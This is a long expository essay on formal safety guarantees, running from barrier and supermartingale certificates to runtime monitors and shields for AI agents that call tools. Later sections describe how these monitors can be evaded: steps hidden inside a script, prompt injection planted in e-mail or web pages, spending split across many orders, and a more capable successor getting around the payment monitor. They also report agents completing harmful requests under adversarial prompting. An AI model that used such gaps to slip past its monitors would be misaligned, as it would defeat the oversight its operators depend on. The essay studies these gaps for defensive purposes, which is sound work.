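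Much larger systems can be certified if they have the right structure. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a network of 13,659 oscillators in 787 seconds on a laptop and a 1,000-segment model of a motorway in 542 seconds. A biological model with 1,000 variables took almost four hours.

These systems are monotone, meaning that raising any variable now never lowers any variable later. For example, extra cars on one stretch of the motorway never lead to fewer cars on another. If "unsafe" also means that some variable is too high, checking the highest and lowest corners of a region is enough to check the whole region. With 13,659 variables, the total number of corners has more than 4,000 digits.

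Alavi and colleagues also use k-induction. For a two-segment motorway, four regions were enough for a proof with a 100-step lookahead, but a one-step proof needed 103,000.

The figure of 13,659 is not the current limit for systems in general, partly because the controller in that example can push every oscillator directly, which makes the network easier to keep safe. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their benchmarks were all monotone to begin with. Without such structure, the number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. In tests by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, FOSSIL solved a nine-variable benchmark in under two seconds, but in tests by Alavi and colleagues, it found no certificate within 12 hours for a three-variable population model.

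### What the proof holds fixed

All these proofs cover unlimited time, but only for one fixed mathematical system. Prajna and Jadbabaie's theorem assumes fixed dynamics, a fixed set of possible disturbances, and fixed sets of initial and unsafe states. Any controller is part of the dynamics.

Small changes to any of these can matter. Suppose the weekly disturbance to the steel store can reach 1.6 tonnes instead of 1. Starting on target, five bad weeks in a row take the stock to 1.6, 2.4, 2.8, 3.0 and then 3.1 tonnes over target, which is outside the safe range. If the disturbance stays within 1 tonne but a retrained agent closes only 30% of the gap each week instead of half, seven bad weeks in a row take the stock outside the range. In both cases the original proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to the store.

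It helps to work out how much error a proof can tolerate. If the agent closes half the gap, the safe range stays invariant for any disturbance up to 1.5 tonnes. A company that has never seen a disturbance above 0.8 tonnes can judge whether that margin is large enough, although its records don't prove that a larger disturbance is impossible.

The dynamics used in a proof may be an approximation. In one benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), solvers must verify the stability of a drone controller, but a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion replaces the equations. A successful proof is about the imitation, and applying it to the drone requires a bound on the difference between the two. Alavi and colleagues also don't need equations, only a simulator, but they must assume that the simulated system is monotone.

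Nobody has equations for how a purchasing agent built on a language model will respond to a supplier's e-mail. The proof about the spending limit doesn't need them because it treats the agent's orders as an unbounded disturbance, so it still holds after the agent is retrained. The proof about the steel store may not hold after retraining, because it depends on the agent closing half the gap every week.

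## What can be promised for ever when chance plays a part?

The proof about the steel store relied on a weekly disturbance of at most 1 tonne. Suppose instead that the disturbance is Gaussian, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 tonne:

$$x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t+d_t,\qquad d_t\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The difference between the stock and its target still has to stay between −3 and 3. The chance of leaving this range in the next week is 6.7% from the edge and lowest, at 0.27%, when the stock is exactly on target. The chance of staying in the range for 1,000 weeks is therefore at most $0.9973^{1000}$, which is below 7%, and the chance of staying in it for ever is zero.

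Reducing the noise only postpones the failure. With a standard deviation of half a tonne, a store that starts on target has at most about a 0.1% chance of leaving the range within a century. That may be good enough for the company.

### Certificates based on expected values

Some systems with Gaussian noise do better. Suppose the agent pays for emergency orders from a reserve fund. The fund's balance $x$, in thousands of dollars, changes each week by an independent Gaussian amount with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and the fund fails if the balance ever reaches zero or less. A loss large enough to empty the fund is possible in any week, but the balance tends to grow, so failure becomes less likely as time passes.

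To turn this into a proof, let $B(x)=e^{-x}$. If $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, the expected value of $B$ next week is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[e^{-(x+0.5+Z)}\bigr]=e^{-x}\cdot e^{-0.5}\cdot e^{0.5}=e^{-x},$$

the same as its value today. This makes $B$ a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its current value. A gambler's wealth in a casino is another example.

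Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how high such a quantity can ever climb. If $M_0, M_1, M_2,\dots$ is a supermartingale that starts at a known value $M_0$ and is never negative, then for any $\lambda>0$

$$\Pr\bigl(M_n\ge\lambda \text{ for some } n\bigr)\le \frac{M_0}{\lambda}.$$

To see why, suppose a gambler goes home on first reaching a wealth of $\lambda$. Going home early cannot raise the gambler's expected wealth, so after $n$ rounds it is still at most the starting wealth $M_0$. If $p$ is the probability that the gambler has reached $\lambda$ by then, the expected wealth is at least $\lambda p$, so $p\le M_0/\lambda$. This bound doesn't depend on $n$, so it also limits the probability of ever reaching $\lambda$.

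If the fund fails, $B$ is at least 1. If the fund starts with $5,000, $B$ starts at $e^{-5}$, so the chance that the fund ever fails is at most 0.7%. If it starts with $10,000, the chance is at most 0.005%.

Oumer and colleagues give the general form of this certificate. For some number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the function $B$ must satisfy four conditions:

- $B$ is never negative.
- $B$ is at most $\gamma$ in every initial state.
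- $B$ is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state that is not unsafe, the expected value of $B$ after one step is no higher than its current value.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $\gamma$. A solver can check these conditions, as it can for the barrier certificates of the previous section.

The bound is sensitive to the world model. If the fund really gains $400 a week on average instead of $500, $e^{-x}$ is no longer a supermartingale. The function $e^{-0.8x}$ still is, but with it the bound for a $5,000 fund rises to 1.8%. If the average gain is zero, the fund is certain to fail eventually.

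The probability of safety that a certificate proves can also be far below the true probability. In an example from Oumer and colleagues, the state halves at each step and receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. It starts between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe states lie between 1.6 and 1.9. The state almost certainly jumps over the unsafe band on the first step and then stays close to zero. Yet a certificate of degree three proved only that the chance of staying safe for ever is at least 0.6%. Degree six raised this bound to 10.8%, and degree ten to 38.9%.

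Even those figures depend on the model freezing the system if it would leave the range from 0 to 3, the only states the model covers. Without the freeze, the noise would eventually carry the state into the unsafe band, though only after an extremely long time, and the chance of staying safe for ever would be zero. The certificate applies to a real machine only if the machine also stops when it would leave that range.

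### Bounds that grow with the horizon

No function can satisfy the four conditions for the Gaussian steel store with $\gamma$ below 1, because the store is certain to fail. A weaker condition lets the expected value of $B$ rise by up to some amount $c$ at each step. Cao and colleagues note that such functions, known as c-martingales, bound the chance of failure over a finite horizon. Over $K$ steps, the bound is

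$$\Pr(\text{failure within } K \text{ steps})\le\gamma+cK .$$

For the steel store, let $B(x)=x^2/9$, which reaches 1 at the edge of the safe range. The expected value of $B$ next week is $(0.25x^2+1)/9$, which is at most $1/9$ above its current value. A store that starts on target therefore has at most a $K/9$ chance of leaving the safe range within $K$ weeks. This bound reaches 1 at $K=9$, so it gives no guarantee for nine weeks or longer.

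A better function keeps the bound informative for longer. With $x^4/81$, $c$ falls to about 0.044, and the bound remains informative for 22 weeks. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) uses nonlinear functions in this way to tighten the bounds for controllers under Gaussian noise, but each of its guarantees covers a fixed number of steps.

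### When lasting safety is possible at all

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, give an exact test for when a lasting guarantee can exist. They consider a system $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,d_t)$ and make these assumptions:

- The function $f$ is continuous.
- The safe set $X$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- The disturbances are independent draws from a single distribution.
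- The possible disturbances form a compact set $D$, and the distribution has full support on it. In other words, disturbances arbitrarily close to any point of $D$ have positive probability.

A robust invariant set is a set of states that no disturbance in $D$ can force the system to leave. The theorem is that some state in $X$ has a positive chance of staying safe for ever exactly when $X$ contains a nonempty, compact robust invariant set.

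For the steel store, suppose the disturbance has full support on the range from $-b$ to $b$. As we have seen, the whole safe range is invariant if $b$ is at most 1.5 tonnes. If $b$ is 1.51, a robust invariant set with highest point $s$ must also contain $0.5s+b$, so $s$ is at least $2b$, or 3.02. That is outside the safe range, so no such set exists. The chance of lasting safety therefore drops from one to zero for every starting state, however rare the largest disturbances are.

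A system that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it, which proves one direction. For the other direction, let $V(x)$ be the probability of staying safe for ever from $x$, and suppose $V$ is positive somewhere. Because $f$ is continuous and $X$ is compact, $V$ has a largest value $m$ on $X$. Let $S$ be the set of states where $V$ equals $m$.

From a state in $S$, the probability of staying safe for ever is the average of $V$ over the possible next states, counting unsafe ones as zero. This average is $m$ and none of the values exceeds $m$, so the next state is in $S$ with probability one. By induction, the system stays in $S$ for ever with probability one. Every state in $S$ is safe, so $m$ must be 1.

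We still have to show that no disturbance can force the system out of $S$. If one did, every disturbance close enough to it would too, because $f$ is continuous and $S$ is closed. Those disturbances have positive probability because the disturbance distribution has full support, and this contradicts what we have just proved.

Since $m$ is either 0 or 1, the best starting state cannot have, say, a 60% chance of lasting safety. Intermediate chances occur only outside $S$, where a run can stay safe forever only by reaching $S or getting ever closer to it. So, under these assumptions, even a probabilistic promise of lasting safety requires a set of states that is safe in the worst case.

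Part of this result is older. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, proved that a compact safe set offers a positive chance of staying safe for ever exactly when it contains an absorbing set, which the system, once inside, stays in with probability one. Their theorem doesn't require bounded noise, so it also covers the Gaussian steel store. Wu and co-authors add that when the disturbances have full support on a compact set, the core is safe against every disturbance, so it can be computed from their range without knowing their probabilities.

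### Certifying a system from samples

This leads to a method in two stages for when the dynamics and the range of disturbances are known, but the distribution is not.

The first stage computes a robust invariant set $S$. The second uses recorded disturbances to find states from which the system probably reaches $S$ without leaving the safe set. It searches for a function $h$ that is zero or negative outside the safe set and, for every recorded disturbance, grows by at least a fixed factor at each step until the system reaches $S$. Since $h$ has an upper limit, this growth can last at most some number of steps $K$ before the system reaches $S$.

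A new disturbance might break the growth condition even though no recorded one did. If $h$ has $m$ adjustable coefficients, the method needs

$$M\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\delta+m+1\right)$$

independent samples. With confidence $1-\delta$, the chance that a new disturbance breaks the condition is then at most $\epsilon$ at every certified state outside $S$. The system reaches $S$ with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^K$, and from then on it is safe for ever. (This is the sense of "PAC", or "probably approximately correct": there is a small chance $\delta$ that the sample was misleading, and a separate allowance $\epsilon$ for error at each step.)

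In one example from Wu and colleagues, the safe set is a disc of radius 1. A point at distance $r$ from the centre moves to distance $|0.5+(0.4+r^2)d|\,r$, where $d$ lies between −1 and 1. In the worst case, $d=1$, the point moves outwards if $r^2>0.1$, so the largest robust invariant set covers 10% of the disc. With 1,528 samples, $\epsilon=0.03$ and 99.9% confidence, the method certified 86.9% of the disc in about three minutes.

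The guarantee varies in strength across that region. From the point $(0.45,0)$, which is outside the core, the certified chance of lasting safety is 94.09%, or $0.97^2$. For states that may need 15 steps to reach the core, it is 63%. Averaged over three sets of random samples, the method certified at least an 80% chance on 43% of the disc.

These are lower bounds based on limited data. The disturbances in the example have a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so the true chance from $(0.45,0)$ is very close to one. More samples would allow a smaller $\epsilon$ and a tighter bound, but they also add constraints, which can shrink the region the method certifies.

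*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier method that also uses sampled disturbances but has no core for the system to reach. On the same example it covers almost the whole disc, but its guarantee over $K$ steps is $0.97^K$, which keeps falling and is below 5% after 100 steps. In the newer method, the guarantee falls only with the steps taken before the system reaches the core.

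### What the theorem leaves out

The reserve fund has a good chance of lasting, although enough bad weeks would exhaust any balance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the fund's safe region is unbounded and its balance can keep growing.

The assumption that disturbances are identically distributed also matters. If large disturbances become rare fast enough that their total risk is finite, a system can have a positive chance of lasting for ever without any robust invariant set. The continuity assumption excludes some ordinary purchasing rules, such as ordering a full truckload whenever stock falls below a threshold.

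A system with Gaussian noise can have a chance of staying within a bounded range for ever if the noise vanishes at some state in that range. Suppose the disturbance to the steel store is proportional to the gap $x_t$ between the store and its target, so that $x_{t+1}=(0.5+z_t)\,x_t$, where $z_t$ is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. A store exactly on target then stays there. From any other state, the expected value of $x^2$ halves each week, so $x^2/9$ is a supermartingale. A store that starts 1 tonne off target therefore has at most a one in nine chance of ever reaching a gap of 3 tonnes.

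The most serious practical limit is that the model must have the dynamics and the range of disturbances exactly right. Tkachev and Abate take a system that is certain to stay safe from some states, and add a small chance $\delta$ at each step of jumping to a random place, which may be outside the safe set. The original model still predicts the next step almost perfectly, but the true chance of staying safe for ever is zero from every state, however small $\delta$ is.

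### A published guarantee that was false

A system that moves continuously cannot jump over the edge of its safe region, so a controller may be able to push it back in time. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) proposed a condition for this. Let $h$ be a function that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must keep the expected rate of change of $h$ at or above $-h$. Without noise, this keeps the system safe because $h$ falls no faster than exponentially and so never reaches zero. Clark's theorem was that the same condition also keeps a system with noise safe for ever with probability one.

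*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows that the theorem, which Clark had published earlier, is false. The counterexample is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a fair random walk, with $h(x)=x$ and the safe region $x\ge0$. The expected rate of change is zero, so the condition holds throughout the safe region. But if the motion starts at zero, its position at any later time is Gaussian with mean zero, so it is negative with probability one half.

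The error was in an induction that moved from one crossing of a chosen level to the next. When a Brownian path reaches a level, it immediately crosses it infinitely many times, so all the crossing times in the proof coincide and the induction never gets past that moment. Five later papers had used the guarantee by the time the error was found. A solver that checks only a certificate's conditions would not have found this mistake, so the proof that those conditions imply the guarantee is also part of the trusted base.

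So and colleagues also derived a condition that does work. If $\mu$ is the expected rate of change of $h$ and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise in it, the controller needs to ensure that

$$\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{h}\ge -h^2\alpha(h)$$

for some increasing function $\alpha$ with $\alpha(0)=0$. Near the edge, $h$ is tiny and $\sigma^2/h$ becomes enormous unless the noise fades. If $\sigma$ shrinks in proportion to $h$, a modest push is enough. If the noise stays constant, the push has to grow without limit.

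Unlimited effort keeps a system safe only if it grows fast enough near the edge of the safe region. With constant noise of strength 1, a push of $1/h$ at distance $h$ from the edge keeps the system from reaching it with probability one. A push of $1/\sqrt h$ also grows without limit, but leaves a positive chance of reaching the edge. Real motors and budgets have limits, and with limited effort and noise that never fades, a system eventually leaves any bounded safe region.

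### Testing a certificate during operation

A supermartingale certificate limits only the average change in $B$, so a single step in which $B$ rises doesn't show that the certificate is wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* describes a monitor that accumulates evidence by placing imaginary bets. Its wealth starts at 1 and grows when $B$ rises more than the certificate allows on average. While the certificate's condition holds, this wealth is a supermartingale that never becomes negative. If the monitor raises an alarm only when its wealth reaches 20, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however long the monitor runs.

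The monitor offers no such assurance that it will detect a real violation. In one test, the researchers weakened a controller by 5%, which broke the certificate's condition at every step. Three versions of the monitor raised the alarm in 19, 12 and 16 of 50 runs. When the researchers weakened the controller by 20%, all three raised the alarm in every run. In a model of a heated building with 8% heat loss, only the version that gave more weight to evidence from similar states detected the problem. It detected it in all 50 runs, with a median delay of 3,043 observations.

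Small violations are hard to detect because they look like ordinary noise. In the paper's detection bound, halving the average size of a violation quadruples the number of observations needed. But a small violation can invalidate a lasting guarantee, so the certificate may no longer hold even if a monitor has raised no alarm for years.

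## Can a runtime monitor keep a changing system within fixed limits?

The payment service that enforces the spending limit is a runtime monitor that blocks violations. Such a monitor offers the strongest lasting guarantee for a system that keeps changing and that nobody can analyse, because the guarantee requires a description only of the monitor and of the effects of the actions it allows. A guarantee about the agent's choices would require a description of how it chooses, which may become obsolete the next time the agent is retrained.

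Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives a general version of the argument for AI agents that act by calling software tools. Let $L$ be the set of acceptable finite sequences of actions, including the empty sequence and every beginning of an acceptable sequence. If the agent has completed the sequence $u$ and proposes action $x$, the monitor releases $x$ only if $ux$ is in $L$.

At the start the completed sequence is empty, so it is in $L$. If the monitor rejects $x$, the completed sequence is still $u$. If it releases $x$, the sequence becomes $ux$, which is in $L$. By induction, the completed sequence is always in $L$, however long the system runs. The proof holds for any source of $x$, including a language model, its successor, an attacker or a random number generator.

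The proof assumes that the monitor handles one action at a time. Suppose the company has spent $900 of its $1,000 limit and two copies of the agent each propose an $80 order at once. If the monitor checks both orders against the $900 before it records either, it approves both, and the total reaches $1,060. The check and the payment therefore have to form a single step that nothing can interrupt.

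Ferrando also separates attempts from completed actions, which matters in a long run because some attempts will fail. If a monitor counts a blocked order as a permanent violation and blocks everything after a violation, one bad proposal permanently stops the agent. Resetting the monitor after each rejection doesn't solve this, because it may erase approvals that later decisions depend on.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

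Fred Schneider, who had defined safety and liveness with Alpern, later proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program and halt it before a bad step. The monitor observes only one run, so it cannot enforce a condition that compares several. It has no access to future steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so it cannot allow a bad beginning that later steps might repair. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

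Schneider describes such monitors as security automata. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and starts in "no file read". Reading a file moves it to "file read", which has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send one.

A monitor that can only halt a program can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for this resource" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program halts. If the limit were ten program steps instead, halting would prevent a violation. The purchasing agent has to answer within ten days of real time, so this kind of monitor can't enforce that deadline.

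A monitor could also run out of memory over an unlimited horizon. Schneider notes that some safety properties require an ever-growing record of the past, although he doubts that practical policies do. The spending limit requires only a running total, but a rule that the agent never pays the same invoice twice seems to require a list of every invoice it has ever paid. A company could avoid this by also rejecting any invoice more than a year old, so that the monitor can delete older ones from its list.

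### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Real monitors can often do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study edit automata, which can also suppress an action or insert one that the program didn't propose. In their definition, an edit automaton enforces a policy only if the resulting run always satisfies the policy and any run that already satisfies it is left unchanged.

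Their monitor holds actions back until the whole sequence so far is acceptable, then releases them together. This enforces what they call renewal properties, for which an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as "an agent that does anything must eventually file an audit". To enforce this policy, the monitor holds back every action until the agent files the audit. If the agent never does, the monitor releases no actions, which also satisfies the policy.

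"The agent eventually ends every equipment rental it starts" is not a renewal property. Suppose the agent starts a second rental before ending the first, a third before ending the second, and so on. It ends every rental, but at least one is always open after the first begins. A monitor waiting for a moment with no open rentals would hold back the whole run, even though the run is acceptable.

Holding actions back works only if they can wait. As Ligatti and co-authors point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an e-mail, see how the program handles the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Most of a purchasing agent's actions are like this. Inserting actions may be more useful to the company. A monitor can enforce the ten-day deadline by sending a standard refusal on day nine, provided that a refusal counts as an answer and the monitor has access to the mail account.

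### Checking in advance, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, compare monitoring with two alternatives. One is static analysis, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs and has to finish in finite time. It can check whether a program stops within 100 steps, because the program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time and the analysis can try every possibility. It can't decide for every program whether the program will ever overwrite the part of a disk that starts the computer, because that would solve the halting problem. A monitor can prevent the overwrite because it only has to look one step ahead and stop the program when it is about to write there.

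This is why a monitor suits a system that nobody can analyse. But it may detect a problem only halfway through an operation that is hard to reverse, whereas static analysis finds it before the system runs.

The other alternative, program rewriting, changes a program before it runs so that it satisfies the policy, without changing how acceptable programs behave. Hamlen and co-authors show that rewriting can enforce some policies that no monitor can. One such policy requires a program to behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file didn't exist. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program does this, but a rewriter can enforce the policy without deciding, by changing the program so that every directory listing omits the file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file, and doesn't affect its behaviour if it would have ignored the file anyway.

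The company can protect its secret bid in the same way. If the agent never receives the bid, and a separate program submits it, the agent's purchases can't reveal it. (The agent must also have no access to anything from which it could work out the bid, such as the finance department's cost estimates.)

### Acting while a safe action still exists

Blocking an action helps only if something safe can happen instead. When the payment service rejects an order, total spending doesn't change, so the service can wait until the last moment to intervene. A monitor for a car has to act earlier, because the car keeps moving while it brakes. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s with braking at 5 m/s². If the monitor and the brakes take half a second to react, the car covers another 10 metres first, so the monitor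 has to intervene at least 50 metres before an obstacle.

This calculation still holds if the driver changes, but it assumes a braking rate that depends on the road. If rain reduces that rate to 4 m/s², the car needs 60 metres to stop. A monitor for a physical system therefore still relies on a model of the world, even though it needs no model of the learner.

Alshiekh and co-authors (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to calculate in advance when a monitor must act. They designed their shield for agents that learn by trial and error, which will otherwise try unsafe actions to find out what happens. Building and using it takes five steps:

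1. Write the safety specification as an automaton.
2. Build a coarse model of the environment that gives the possible results of each action in each state.
3. Remove every state that violates the specification.
4. Remove every state in which each available action could lead to a removed state, and repeat until no more states have to go.
5. During operation, allow an action only if all its possible results are among the remaining states, and otherwise replace it with one that meets this condition.

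Consider a car on a road divided into cells, with $d$ free cells before a wall. At each step the car can raise or lower its speed by one, or keep it, and then moves forward that number of cells. At speed 4 the best it can do is move 3 cells, then 2, then 1, and then stop. The first round of step 4 removes the states with speed 4 and fewer than 3 free cells, because the car would hit the wall at once. The second round removes those with fewer than 5, and the third those with fewer than 6. In general, the states that remain are those with

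$$d\ge (v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1=\frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

Suppose the car has speed 3 and 6 free cells. If it accelerates to speed 4, it moves 4 cells and has 2 left, but it needs 6 to stop, so the shield forbids this. If it keeps its speed, it has 3 cells left and needs exactly 3 to stop, so the shield allows it. The shield then allows only braking at the next step.

The remaining states form an inductive invariant for the car and shield together. From each of them, at least one action keeps the car within this set, so the shield always has a safe action available. The shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice or correct the agent's choice afterwards. Either way, the agent can keep learning, because the calculation uses only the specification and the model of the environment. But the calculation has to cover every state in the model, so it is practical only when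 the model is fairly small.

### A simple backup controller

The Simplex design, described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001), uses two controllers and doesn't require calculating every safe action. A complex controller, which nobody has verified, normally runs the system. A simple one performs less well, but engineers have proved that it will keep the system safe if it takes over anywhere within a certain region of states. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the complex one can take the system out of that region. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one that used the control laws of the older 747.

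The same design repairs the proof about the steel store. Let $x_t$ again be the gap between the stock and its target in tonnes, and let $u_t$ be the correction that the agent's orders make, so that

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+d_t,\qquad -1\le d_t\le 1 .$$

The backup rule closes half the gap, $u_t=-0.5\,x_t$. The monitor accepts the agent's proposal if $|x_t+u_t|\le 2$ and otherwise uses the backup rule. If the monitor accepts the proposal, next week's gap is at most $2+1=3$ tonnes. If it uses the backup rule when this week's gap is within 3 tonnes, next week's gap is at most $1.5+1=2.5$ tonnes. The store therefore stays in its safe range whatever the agent proposes.

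This covers even the retrained agent that closes only 30% of the gap. When the gap is 2.8 tonnes, the agent's proposal would leave 1.96 tonnes, so the monitor accepts the proposal. When the gap is 3 tonnes, the proposal would leave 2.1 tonnes, so the monitor uses the backup rule.

The bound on $d_t$ must also hold whatever the agent does. If the agent chooses the suppliers, a retrained version might pick a cheaper one whose deliveries fall short by 2 tonnes, and the proof would no longer apply. The proof can leave out the learner only if the learner can't affect anything else the proof assumes. Here the company could let the agent order only from suppliers whose reliability it has already established.

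### Monitors for agents that call tools

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a function that looks up an order or issues a refund. Each call has a name and arguments that a program can read, so tool calls are a natural point to monitor. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which checks each call while the model is still generating it.

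Developers write rules in a small language with terms such as "before" and "after". One rule for a shop's customer-service agent is that before it looks up an order, it must have identified the customer by e-mail address, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It fetches any facts that the rules need from the shop's database, such as who owns the order.
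2. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls.
3. It asks a solver whether any continuation of this record satisfies all the rules.
4. If the solver finds one, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call and makes the model generate another.

A call also fails the check if the solver runs out of time, so undecided calls don't get through. When a call fails, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and regenerate it if the model is open. Commercial providers don't reveal all the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C repeats the whole request. After a fixed number of failures, it issues a harmless call that reports an error.

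Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C lets through. A record complies as long as the logic allows some continuation that would satisfy the rules. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, opening a file complies because the agent could close it later, but the solver doesn't check that the tool for closing files will work. An agent that tries to finish with the file still open receives an error status, and the theorem about complete sessions covers only sessions that end without an error status.

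The tests of Agent-C covered 165 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, plus 34 more in which the customer tried to make the agent break the rules. Across all 199, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of the ordinary shop tasks but only 24% of the adversarial ones, where it completed the harmful request 29% of the time. With Agent-C, neither model completed any harmful request.

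Kamath and colleagues measured compliance against the rules that Agent-C enforces, so the theorem predicts the score of 100%. The score shows that the implementation worked, but not that the agent was useful. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 44% of the ordinary airline tasks, slightly more than without it.

The results also illustrate how little the guarantee depends on the model. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed the rules in 23% of ordinary shop tasks on its own and in 100% with Agent-C. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) reports a similar pattern with ContrAgent, which compiles rules into automata. The paper measures how often agents correctly refused tasks that seven organisations' operating procedures forbid. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 32% of the time without the procedures, 94% with the procedures in its prompt,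 and 98% with ContrAgent. A weaker version of the model did so only 45% of the time with the procedures in its prompt, but still 98% with ContrAgent.

### Does every relevant action pass the monitor?

Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages can fail if its list of ways to send one is incomplete, and some of those ways may be buried deep in the system. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a failure of this kind in *VIGIL*. Their monitor checks an agent's tool calls against the written instructions that come with its tools. It caught 69 of 72 runs that broke the instructions and raised 8 false alarms in 80 runs that didn't. In one of the runs it missed, the agent called a script that archived a file and deleted the original without first running the check of the archive that the instructions required. The monitor saw the call to the script but not the steps inside it.

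Some harm involves no tool call. Xiao and co-authors replayed recorded attempts to take over an agent with text planted in an e-mail or a web page. ContrAgent reduced the success rate of these attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious call, but it might have given the user a false answer or abandoned the task. In the rest, the agent made a harmful call using values that were legitimate in themselves.

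### Can the system alter the monitor?

The agent must also be unable to change the monitor's rules, its records or the information it receives. Schneider calls this isolation and requires, for example, that the monitored program can't write to the monitor's memory. Isolation is easy to neglect in practice, and Ferrando's own software doesn't protect a monitor from malicious code running in the same process.

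Isolation is also where changes in the learner matter most. The induction covers every possible agent, but a security test of the payment service covers only the attacks already tried. A more capable successor may find a way around the service that today's agent would miss, and the proof would then no longer apply. The proof is more useful to the company if the monitor runs on a separate machine and holds the only password for making payments, because that leaves fewer things to attack.

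### Is the harm visible to the monitor?

If a monitor cannot distinguish two histories that require different decisions, it must get one of the decisions wrong. Ferrando tested this with eight requests to publish a report about an incident. Two of the requests had both the necessary approval and acceptable content. With full information, the monitors made every decision correctly. When Ferrando removed the labels that identified each incident, the monitors let the agent use the approval for one incident to publish a report about another. When he instead hid the channel that carried the approvals, the monitors blocked both legitimate reports.

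Some rules concern things that no simple program can recognise, such as whether the agent greeted a customer warmly. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use a language model to label such events and temporal logic to check their order. They found that language models asked to judge whole runs alone become less accurate as the events get further apart, which is a particular problem in long runs. Splitting the work this way avoids that problem, but any guarantee then depends on the labels being correct. Their system can also predict violations and intervene early, which significantly reduced the number of violations but did not eliminate them.

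### Are the rules right?

In one false alarm that Li and colleagues describe, the monitor flagged an agent for moving a single calendar appointment. The rule covered only bulk changes, but the language model that translated the rules into logic had dropped the word "bulk". A missing rule is more dangerous, because the monitor raises no alarm. Li and colleagues found that NVIDIA's instructions for running jobs on a computing cluster set no limit on retries, so an agent could keep resubmitting failed jobs and paying for the processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

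A rule can also be too narrow. If the payment service only rejects single orders above $1,000, an agent can spend $20,000 by placing 20 orders. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how each step of a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result that nobody would have approved. The monitor can stop the 20 orders by adding them up and enforcing a limit on total spending. But that limit wouldn't block a series of reasonable orders that leaves the company dependent on one unreliable supplier. Someone would have to anticipate that problem and write another rule for it.

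## What can be guaranteed while a system goes on learning?

When a safety guarantee relies on a runtime monitor, the proof doesn't cover the learner, so the guarantee extends only to the rules someone has written for the monitor to enforce. A guarantee about the learner itself can cover more, but it requires restricting how the learner learns.

### Confining the weights

Take the steel store again, this time without a backup controller, and let $k$ be the fraction of the gap that the agent's orders close each week:

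$$x_{t+1}=(1-k)\,x_t+d_t,\qquad -1\le d_t\le 1 .$$

Retraining changes $k$. The safe range from −3 to 3 is invariant exactly when $3\,|1-k|+1\le 3$, which means that $k$ lies between 1/3 and 5/3. Because the same range is invariant for every $k$ in this interval, the company can retrain the agent as often as it likes, even every week, provided it moves any $k$ outside the interval back to the nearest end.

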